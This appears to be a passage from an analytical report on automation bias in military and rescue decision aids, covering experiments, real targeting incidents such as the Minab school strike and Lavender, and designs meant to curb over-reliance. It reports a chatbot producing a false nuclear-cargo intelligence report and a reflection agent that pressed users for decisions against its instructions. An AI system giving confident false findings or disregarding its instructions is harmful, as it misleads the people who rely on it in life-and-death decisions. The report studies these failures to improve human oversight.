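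This shows that advice influences cadets, but not that they rely on it too much, because no option was correct. Some may have welcomed a consideration they had overlooked. No group answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could easily have missed a gap of 20 percentage points between robot and human advisers.

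### Why the results differ

The experiments gave people very different evidence to work with and counted different things.

| Experiment | What people had to go on | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | An aircraft seen for 7 or 10 seconds, and a guide to its features | Switches to right or wrong advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Intelligence from an analyst or software, in more or less detail | Approved strikes |
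| Dobos and colleagues | A video of about 20 seconds | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire |
| Holbrook and colleagues | The memory of a symbol shown for 0.65 seconds | Reversals after random disagreement |
| Tossell and colleagues | Their own values | Changes in a moral choice |

The evidence people had available is probably the main reason the results differ. People who could examine the aircraft or the video mostly kept to their own judgment, while those who had only a fading memory usually gave in. Both the cadets and Holbrook's participants had an adviser that was no better than chance, and their own accuracy was similar, at 77% in practice for the cadets and 72% for Holbrook's participants. Yet the cadets gave up roughly a tenth of their right answers, and Holbrook's participants gave up about half. Military training may explain part of this gap, since Holbrook and colleagues did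 not test soldiers. A talking robot with a face may also be harder to ignore than a line of text.

Warnings that the adviser can be wrong do not explain the pattern, because both groups received them. The Australian trainees seemed to ignore the labels, but people followed Holbrook's robot even though it told them it could be wrong. A warning may have more effect on someone who has another source of information.

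High stakes seem to make people more careful about killing, which is different from distrusting machines. In the Israeli experiments, accepting the advice meant approving a strike, so both caution about killing and distrust of the software would lead officers to reject it. Holbrook's robot could recommend either answer, and participants who had first identified people as allies were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies. The Israeli team could separate the two motives by having the software advise against some strikes. If officers distrust algorithms themselves, they should also resist advice to hold fire more when it comes from software than from an analyst. If they are mainly reluctant to kill on uncertain information, that difference should shrink or disappear.

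Only the Israeli study found a clear preference for human advisers. The West Point cadets treated human and AI advice about the same, and so did the cadets given the moral dilemma. In the nine-country survey, the preference depended on how much the adviser had been tested. The Israeli participants may therefore have been reacting to their assumptions about the software's accuracy, and a different description of the software might have changed the result.

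Questionnaires about trust would not answer this question, because people's ratings only weakly predict what they do. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, differences in rated trust accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in how often people followed an automated aid. Participants followed the aid in 68% of the trials in which it was wrong. An officer may sincerely report distrusting AI and still accept most of its recommendations.

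The kind of mistake an aid makes probably also affects how much operators trust it. Designers of software that looks for naval mines in sonar images usually set it to raise too many alarms, because missing a mine is worse. Frequent false alarms may lower operators' trust and reliance, according to Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. They tested a mine-detection aid at two false-alarm rates and told only some participants that the rate had changed. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines a related question with an imperfect aid for preventing drone collisions. An operator who has heard ten needless collision warnings may ignore the eleventh, while one whose aid rarely gives a warning may stop watching the map. The aircraft and robot experiments used random advice, so they cannot separate these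 two effects.

Missed alerts are the largest gap in the evidence from soldiers. The cadet experiment and the other four in the table could not test for them because participants received advice about a case already in front of them. Researchers could easily test this with the Australian set-up by labeling the vehicles and buildings in a clip, leaving an armed man unlabeled, and comparing how often trainees notice him with and without the other labels.

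## What has gone wrong in real operations?

Over-reliance on software has contributed to deadly mistakes in real operations, but it is rarely the only cause. One crew misread correct data. In another case, a force relied on records years out of date. To separate the causes, it helps to ask what the system showed, what people could have checked, how long they had, and whether the main failure was over-reliance, aversion to the software, bad data or a command decision. The answers are less certain than those from experiments because much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials and unpublished inquiries.

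### Two older cases

In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, calls automation bias a primary cause. In this account, the ship's Aegis combat system marked the airliner with a fighter jet's icon, and the crew trusted the icon even though a fighter is half the airliner's size.

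The Navy's investigation supports a different reading. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending and sending a military one. The military code probably came from another aircraft still on the ground at the airport, so the "fighter" label seems to have begun with a human mistake. The crew had only about seven minutes between the airliner's takeoff and the missile launch, and they were in a gun battle with Iranian boats, but they could have read the altitude on their consoles. They made too little use of correct data, probably because they expected an attack rather than because they distrusted the software.

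The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq in 2003 are a closer example of over-reliance. American Patriot air-defense batteries hit a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The software had classified both aircraft as incoming missiles. According to the British inquiry, the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide and lacked communications equipment that would have given them more information. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

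A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later criticized the batteries' largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust the software. The crew's decision was probably not automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' narrow definition, because the crew had so little to check the label against. The Army's earlier decision about how the batteries would operate was more important.

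### A chatbot's error in an official report

In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the story rests on four anonymous sources.

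Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that an analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the mistake.

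The second use of AI made the error harder to spot because a standard report looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources. The officers who received it may not have known a chatbot was involved, so they were relying on the analyst and the format. A label disclosing the chatbot's role might have prompted an earlier check.

The analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the original intelligence. Nobody has published a timetable, but a cargo ship is slow, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the analyst had only minutes. It therefore looks as if one person relied too heavily on the chatbot and others passed on the result without knowing this.

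The claim also needed more checking than usual because it was so unlikely. Most such alerts would be false, as with alerts about rare hostile aircraft. If one ship in 1,000 carried nuclear components and a chatbot wrongly flagged 1% of the others, at most about one in 11 flagged ships would be carrying them.

According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, officials examined the information behind the report only shortly before the planned boarding. It is unclear what checks the report had gone through before then, so either a routine procedure or one curious officer may have caught the error. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* adds that CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which AI tool the analyst had used.

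Within five months, more than 1.3 million military personnel entered tens of millions of prompts into the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service. Even if only one prompt in a million led to an error this serious, there would have been dozens of such errors.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The U.S. military has not officially accepted responsibility, but a preliminary inquiry reportedly found American forces responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads U.S. Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

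The reported death toll varies by source. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Amnesty International's count of 156, including 120 children, and Iranian state media's figure of at least 168 children and 14 teachers. Military Times gives at least 168 as the total number of people killed, not the number of children. TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* puts the total at 175.

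The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between the two and a separate entrance to the school. But the military's main target database still listed the site as a Guard facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the record.

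The old classification then went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets and plan strikes. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's account of the unpublished Pentagon inquiry, reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders all reviewed the site. Confidence that it was military remained high throughout.

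Any of the reviewers could have found evidence against the classification. Recent satellite images showed a playground and sports markings, and the school had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that people who saw current images without older ones for comparison would have had little reason to doubt the record.

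Reviewers also had little time. After diplomatic talks collapsed, staff had to assess more than 1,000 targets within days. They would normally have rechecked each target in the last 24 to 48 hours and sent anything odd for a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison for Minab.

### Competing explanations for the strike

Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target lists over many years for missing the changes in the images or failing to put what they knew into the database. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind the software, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to do it, a loss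 of skill that automation had not caused.

A second explanation puts more blame on commanders. Sources told CNN in July that the targeting systems had marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review, but senior commanders approved some strikes based on those records anyway. Two of the sources cited "expediency" and said the decision contributed directly to the attack on the school.

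This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account, in which everyone was confident in the record. Both could be true if only senior commanders saw the warnings, or if so many records carried warnings that staff no longer took much notice of them. If commanders saw a warning about Minab and had time to act on it, their failure was the most serious, because they knew the record might be wrong and could have left the site off the first day's list.

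The third explanation is reliance on AI. According to Bloomberg, some personnel expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven raised no effective warning about the school, and these staff apparently took that as a sign that the record was sound. This would be an error of omission, which the experiments with soldiers could not test. Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Even if Palantir is right, staff could still have relied on Maven for a check that it was not designed to make.

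In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports a similar view from former officials, who think that the systems mostly worked as programmed and that people may be unable to keep up with them.

The evidence best supports the explanation that bad data and hurried command decisions together caused the mistake, and that reliance on Maven was one reason nobody caught it. Removing the AI would not have corrected the database. It might have slowed the planning enough for someone to check the site, or the same old record might still have appeared on a shorter target list.

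Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can search far more information than a human team. A later test by Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI, gives reason to doubt this. Vals ran simulated targeting tasks on models from eight companies. Many of the models regularly identified the Minab school as a military target from satellite images taken as recently as 2025, according to the Bulgarian news article *Цивилни, линейки и училища са военни цели* ("Civilians, Ambulances and Schools Are Military Targets"). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose the school most often. An earlier Claude model was part of Maven during the Iran campaign, but Anthropic stresses that the test measured image recognition and not the model's part in any real operation. The test shows only that a current model can make the same mistake when it looks at the building,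 and an internet search might still have found the school's website.

The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so the public does not know exactly what Maven displayed about the site, whether the site's record included a warning, or whether commanders ordered target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

### More AI to check the intelligence

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building is in civilian use. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for reviewing old targets before a strike.

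These changes address the actual failure at Minab, but they may not reduce dependence on algorithms, because reviewers may stop looking for problems that Maven has not flagged. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are out of date and reviewers working alone catch half.

| | Outdated targets that get through |
|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 5 |
| Software catches 60%, and reviewers catch half of the rest | 2 |
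| Software catches 60%, and reviewers check only what it flags | 4 |
| Software catches 40%, and reviewers check only what it flags | 6 |

In the last row, the new safeguard does more harm than good. No one has published how many outdated records Maven catches, or whether reviewers have changed their habits since it began flagging the outdated ones.

Maven also cannot correct the main database. If an analyst removes a school from one strike list but nobody fixes its record there, the school may appear on the next list.

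The military has meanwhile cut the staff responsible for considering harm to civilians. CENTCOM reduced its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, though it later restored a few posts, and nobody on the team reviewed Minab before the strike. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. It also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant could help the nine remaining staff work faster, but they have less time to find its mistakes than a staff of 40 would have had.

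Maven is also replacing other tools. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has taken over from "six, eight, ten" systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), and more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A single platform could prevent another lost note like the one from 2019 if it includes every source, but it leaves staff with fewer separate systems that might contradict it. The changes seem to make CENTCOM less dependent on an old database and more dependent on Maven.

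### Lavender and the errors commanders accepted

Lavender is an Israeli system that rates how likely people in Gaza are to belong to an armed group. At one stage it identified 37,000 potential targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an Israeli intelligence source who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt useful only as "a stamp of approval". The Israeli military disputes this account. It says Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts must verify each target independently.

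The number of targets alone does not explain why the source spent only 20 seconds checking each one. The source approved "dozens" of targets a day. Checking 50 targets at 20 seconds each takes less than 17 minutes, and an eight-hour shift would have left more than nine minutes for each, though the source may have had other duties. The 20 seconds therefore does not prove, as many people think it does, that the software was too fast for its reviewers.

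Later reporting puts more weight on the error rate that commanders accepted. *+972 Magazine*, which revealed the system in 2024, had already reported that intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90% were correct, and then received permission to adopt the lists widely. The main remaining check was whether the target was a man. That would catch a woman's phone on the list, but not a man whose name resembled a militant's or a policeman whom the software had mistaken for a militant.

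If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there. The rule for weighing false alarms against misses justifies acting on a 90% chance only if killing the wrong person is at most nine times as bad as letting a militant go. That calculation leaves out relatives and neighbors who die in the same strike.

On this account, the main failure was a decision by commanders. A reviewer who approved nearly everything was carrying out a policy that already allowed for one wrong name in ten. Longer checks would have helped only if reviewers had other evidence and permission to reject names based on it. The Brennan Center cites media investigations that found too little corroboration of AI-recommended targets in Gaza.

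Over-reliance may have made the policy worse. The 90% figure came from one sample early in the war. If commanders kept using it after the population or the criteria changed, they were relying on a figure that no longer applied. Without the military's records, outsiders cannot tell how often that happened.

### Maven's earlier record

Project Maven began in 2017 to have AI find objects in drone video. If anything, its first users trusted it too little. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Their distrust was reasonable, since more than half of its detections were wrong. They later found a use for it. During one raid, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human observers had missed. A tool that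 is usually wrong can still help if someone can check its alerts quickly and safely.

In Syria in 2019, a correct detection led to a disputed attack. While American troops raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm laborers on their way home. The U.S. military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The detection did not show who was in the vehicle, so the commander had to judge that during the raid.

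By 2022, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was using Maven to pass Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, as many as 267 in one day. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the software: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Speed alone does not show over-reliance, since those approvals could have been sound if the targets were obvious.

The software's accuracy is more worrying. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, its accuracy fell below 30%. If their errors were independent, Maven would be right in only 22% of its disagreements with an analyst, so the analyst should usually overrule it. The software may have improved since then.

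Some units could no longer do the same amount of work without software. A senior intelligence official claimed that a targeting team of 20, using Maven, had outperformed the cell of about 2,000 people that supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If Maven failed, even 20 highly skilled people could not do that much work by hand.

### What the Somalia figures can show

In November 2026, Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, published the first attempt to compare civilian deaths in a war before and after Maven was introduced. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses the group's records of alleged American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures, from which the deaths per strike are calculated.

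| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged U.S. strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have caused about 60 deaths, 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths reflect the higher number of deaths per strike. That increase is less certain, because one or two very deadly attacks can shift the average. The rise from about 1 in 7 strikes to slightly more than 1 in 5 could also be chance, because the first period had only 64 strikes.

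Maven could have contributed to the rise in strikes, since the project's aims included finding more targets and attacking them faster. But looser rules for strikes are another obvious explanation. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and the military loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

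The timing suggests that these changes mattered a great deal. Airwars had earlier found that strikes in Somalia began to increase in July 2017, five months before Maven arrived, and counted 33 from then until about the end of the year. That is roughly five or six a month, compared with an average of 2.7 in the "before" period and 6.4 in the "after" period. The two analyses may have counted strikes differently, but most of the increase seems to have come before anyone in Somalia used Maven. The comparison averages over two years, so it combines a quiet period under strict rules with a busy one under looser rules.

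The counts are also uncertain. Several forces carry out strikes in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria may attribute some of their attacks to the United States. Narrow criteria may miss U.S. strikes, because the U.S. has in the past passed off covert strikes as other forces' work. The U.S. military's figures are far lower. By early 2020 it had acknowledged two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations, according to The Intercept (2020).

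A strike near El Buur, Somalia, in April 2018 killed a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. The strike came after Maven's arrival, but the military's review describes familiar human problems. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023) reports that analysts felt pressure to strike as quickly as possible and could not agree on how many people were in the vehicle. In a comparison by date, these deaths would still count as part of the rise after Maven.

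The headline of Shabibi's version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, gets the order of events right but suggests that AI caused the rise. The article itself is more careful, naming the rule changes and describing firm conclusions about AI's role as "nigh impossible". It also finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, which is a fair challenge to officials who promised that it would. But the data cannot show that Maven failed to reduce harm, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died under the looser rules without it.

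A better test would compare Somalia with a place where the rules changed in the same way but Maven arrived later or not at all. Comparing strikes that used Maven with similar ones that did not would be better still, but the military may not have the records to do so. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A CENTCOM official had publicly credited Maven with helping to find the targets of that night's raids. When Airwars asked about this strike, a spokesperson first said there was no sign of AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those the official had described.

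## Which designs of a decision aid reduce over-reliance?

Designs that make people judge a case before they see the advice have some of the best experimental support for reducing over-reliance. However, they take time and often improve overall accuracy only slightly, if at all, because people who resist more wrong advice also tend to resist some correct advice. Confidence scores, labels and explanations usually take less time, but their effects are less reliable. Researchers have tested few of these measures on soldiers or rescuers.

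### Judging before seeing the advice

An officer who decides what a truck is before the screen shows "missile launcher" cannot use that label as a starting point. Swaroop and colleagues tested this order with their puzzles about medicines for aliens. In their second experiment, people working against a timer followed poor or wrong advice 59% of the time when they saw it first and 44% when they had to answer first. Answering first took 55 seconds per puzzle rather than 41.

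People scored almost the same on average whether they answered first (0.76) or saw the advice first (0.74). The advice was poor or wrong in only about 40% of puzzles, so the 15-point drop in over-reliance affected about 6% of all puzzles, and people who rejected bad advice did not always find the best medicine. Answering first also slowed people from about 88 puzzles an hour to 65. At those speeds, a rescue service with 88 reports waiting would delay 23 of them for very little gain in accuracy.

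Answering before seeing the advice helped some people much more than others. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two halves by how often they followed bad advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the half who followed it more often scored about 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The other half did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. Behavior in the first ten minutes also predicted who would over-rely in the last ten, so an aid could withhold its advice on hard cases only from users likely to over-rely. This analysis was exploratory and needs a separate test.

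Having people answer before they see the aid's advice is not enough to prevent over-reliance when they have little evidence of their own. Holbrook's participants answered before the robot spoke but still gave up about half of their right answers. Swaroop and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts, by contrast, may pay less attention to advice once they have worked out an answer, which does harm if the aid is more accurate than they are.

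### Pauses and questions

Researchers call designs that interrupt quick acceptance of advice "cognitive forcing". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of them on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time advised them. Depending on the design, participants had to click a button to see the advice, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. The three designs did about equally well.

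| | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people working without AI still did much better in those cases. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the figures, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

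Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 points when the AI was right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, it would lower overall accuracy by almost four points. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, but they suggest that forcing suits poor aids better than good ones.

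Later results on cognitive forcing are mixed. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists it among the measures with a positive influence. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs performed worst with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and links this to "alert fatigue", where doctors see so many warnings that they stop responding. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the designs that reduce over-reliance most are often those that users find most frustrating. A frustrated crew may try to switch them off.

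### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the aid's estimate of the chance that its answer is right, and it takes only a second or two to read. Calibrated scores match the results, so about 80 of every 100 answers marked 80% are right. Calibration matters whenever a decision has a threshold. An officer who requires a 90% chance that a vehicle is hostile can act on a calibrated score of 92%. If answers with that score are right only 70% of the time, the officer will approve many wrongful strikes while believing that each one meets the rule.

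Developers check calibration by grouping past answers by confidence score and counting how many in each group were right. With 100 answers marked 90%, the result has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Developers need to know which answers were right, and armed forces often don't learn this after a strike. The check covers only the conditions in which developers collected the answers.

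Chen (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six designs in a diabetes exercise with 108 people and reports that confidence levels, text explanations and performance charts each improved participants' accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding a confidence score to an explanation. People who see a low score know to be careful, but they also need some way to find the right answer.

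### Explanations

An explanation shows the basis for the aid's answer, for example by outlining the tube on a truck that led the software to label the truck a launcher. Explanations can reduce unwarranted distrust, as more detailed information did in the Israeli experiment on strikes, but they can also make people trust a wrong answer. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which participants knew that an aid had made twice as many errors as they had. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more.

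*AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. An outline around the tube meets this condition because the officer can check it by looking at the tube. A paragraph about 40 sensor readings probably doesn't, and even a 50-word explanation takes more than 12 seconds to read at four words a second.

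Explanations may still help people who already have doubts. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, explanations led users to think longer when they disagreed with the model. But the same article cites evidence that explanations can make serious errors harder to notice, because they give an impression of rigor. Ahmed and colleagues write that too much detail can exhaust people and lead them to accept the advice again. The safest explanation is therefore a short one that points to something visible.

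### Labels for source, age and AI authorship

A label can show where information came from, when somebody last checked it and whether an AI wrote it. A date might have raised doubts about the record for the school in Minab, as might an AI label on the report about the Chinese ship. On a swarm's map, a label could distinguish a clear sighting from a glimpse through dust. People can read a label in a second or two, but acting on it may mean finding a newer image, which can take minutes.

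There is little direct evidence that labels reduce over-reliance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research showing that clickable sources influence trust in AI, but a change in trust doesn't mean that people open the sources or reject more wrong answers.

Labeling advice as AI-written may increase over-reliance. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) in which players saw a stranger's past choices and decided whether to cooperate. Among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when given advice to cooperate that was labeled as coming from an AI. The same advice labeled as an expert's had no significant effect. An "AI-written" label is therefore safer with a link to the original intelligence and an instruction to check it.

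Age labels are also of little use if almost every record has one. If 900 of 1,000 targets have a warning, the warnings barely reduce the number to check.

### Independent second sources

*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, recommends designs that let users cross-check an aid's output against another source of information. Cross-checking works best when the aid and the other source make different mistakes.

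In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems check them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Adding a second classifier to disaster mapping has the same weakness, since it cannot find a damaged house on a street that no drone photographed.

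Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also increase as checkers are added. If five checkers each independently flag 5% of sound recommendations by mistake, together they will flag about 23%, and someone has to investigate each one. A new drone flight or a call to a patrol takes minutes, but it brings new evidence.

### Planted errors

A supervisor can measure reviewers' vigilance by slipping known errors into their list and counting how many they catch. *The extended hollowed mind* suggests also recording how long people spend checking and the quality of the evidence they consult.

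In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. Noticing an error often did not change their own rating. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. A test of targeting staff should therefore record whether they approve the target as well as whether they express doubt.

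The false-alarm rate matters as much as the catch rate, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give a numerical example of an organization whose automated checker has just failed. At the same skill level, its staff catch 21.5% of errors if they accept a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 50.6% if they accept 20%.

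Results from the same model suggest that people should also be tested with the aid switched off. A better checker raised the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3% while it worked, but the organization then stopped practicing. When the checker failed, the organization's staff caught 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in an organization with a weaker checker. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from a real workplace.

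Four planted errors an hour, at 18 seconds each, take only 72 seconds. But collecting 100 results at that rate takes 25 hours, and a catch rate of 44% would still have a margin of error of about ten points. With only 20 results, the margin would be about 22 points.

Planted errors can also cause accidents. A planted target could be passed to a weapon, or a planted casualty could send a crew to an empty house, so the software has to remove them before anyone acts. Reviewers who expect tests may dismiss a strange but real case as a test.

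### When is it wrong to follow the machine?

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that following an aid can be wrong even if the aid is usually right. They object to "strong" automation bias, in which an operator follows a recommendation despite having seen contrary evidence. They accept that deference may be rational when a system is reliably and significantly better than people at a task that people cannot check in a reasonable time.

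Part of Jovchevski and colleagues' argument concerns the operator's autonomy. They imagine a radiologist who sees two well-known warning signs of cancer, a lung nodule with spiky edges and a long history of smoking, but sends the patient home because the software labeled the nodule benign. The radiologist has acted against their own judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this argument works only for confident operators. For the others, they ask whether trust in the system falls after repeated mistakes. If it never does, the operator may have lost the ability to revise that trust. Employers can encourage this by requiring a long justification for rejecting advice but none for accepting it.

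They also argue that operators have an obligation to the people affected. A human takes part in a life-and-death decision so that someone can justify it by the facts of the case, not by how often the system is right. They consider a deadly mistake more troubling when a person approves it because the system is usually right than when a fully autonomous weapon makes the same mistake.

But an aid's record is also evidence about the case at hand. Suppose an officer is right 77% of the time, as the cadets were in practice, and an aid is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the aid is right in 85% of their disagreements. An officer who overrides the aid will usually be wrong, and other people will bear the consequences. Accuracy is part of what the officer owes them, so the officer should often follow an accurate aid even when in doubt.

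This reply is convincing for ordinary doubts, but it fails when the operator knows something that makes the record a poor guide. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who knows that the scoring software was trained on data with too few gig workers, and whose applicant has the irregular income typical of gig work. The software's general accuracy is then weak evidence about this applicant. An operator who knows that a classifier has never been tested in snow is in the same position on a snowy day.

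Jovchevski and colleagues' use of evidence also has the same weakness as case-by-case scoring, because it depends on how each case turned out. Rosbach's pathology experts switched to the AI's answer in 67 cases. Jovchevski and colleagues count 38 of these, in which the experts gave up a correct estimate, as strong automation bias, but not the other 29, in which switching helped.

### Reflection machines and defeaters

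Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools to make operators think about a recommendation before they accept it. One is a reflection machine, which prompts the operator with questions such as why the aid made the recommendation, what else could explain the evidence and what the aid might have overlooked. The researchers expect people to over-rely on this machine less than on an ordinary aid because it gives no answer of its own.

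They admit that it does not suit decisions made within seconds, and that operators may learn to click through the questions. They suggest adapting the questions to the operator's replies and asking some of them before a mission, when there is more time.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a randomized trial of an AI reflection agent that was instructed to ask gently challenging questions and to get a decision at each step. It almost never asked the challenging questions, but it pressed for decisions and asked again when people hesitated. People who faced more of these demands had more doubts afterward. Participants who answered the same decision questions in a journal were not harmed. A reflection machine meant to slow an officer's targeting decisions could likewise hurry those decisions instead.

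The other tool, the defeater, shows the operator a reason to doubt the recommendation. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, who proposed the idea in 2025, distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the data, for instance that nobody has checked a building's record for years. A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different answer, such as a playground in the latest image of a supposed military site. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer the rebutting kind for countering automation bias because it shows the operator the contrary evidence.

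An operator may read one defeater in a few seconds, but too many will overload operators or lead them to ignore them all. Showing no defeater is also risky, because officers may take the blank space as proof that a target is sound, as some staff apparently did with Maven before the Minab strike. The display should at least show which checks the software ran. Jovchevski and colleagues support both tools with arguments and examples, but not with a trial in military operations.

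### Testing the aid in the conditions of use

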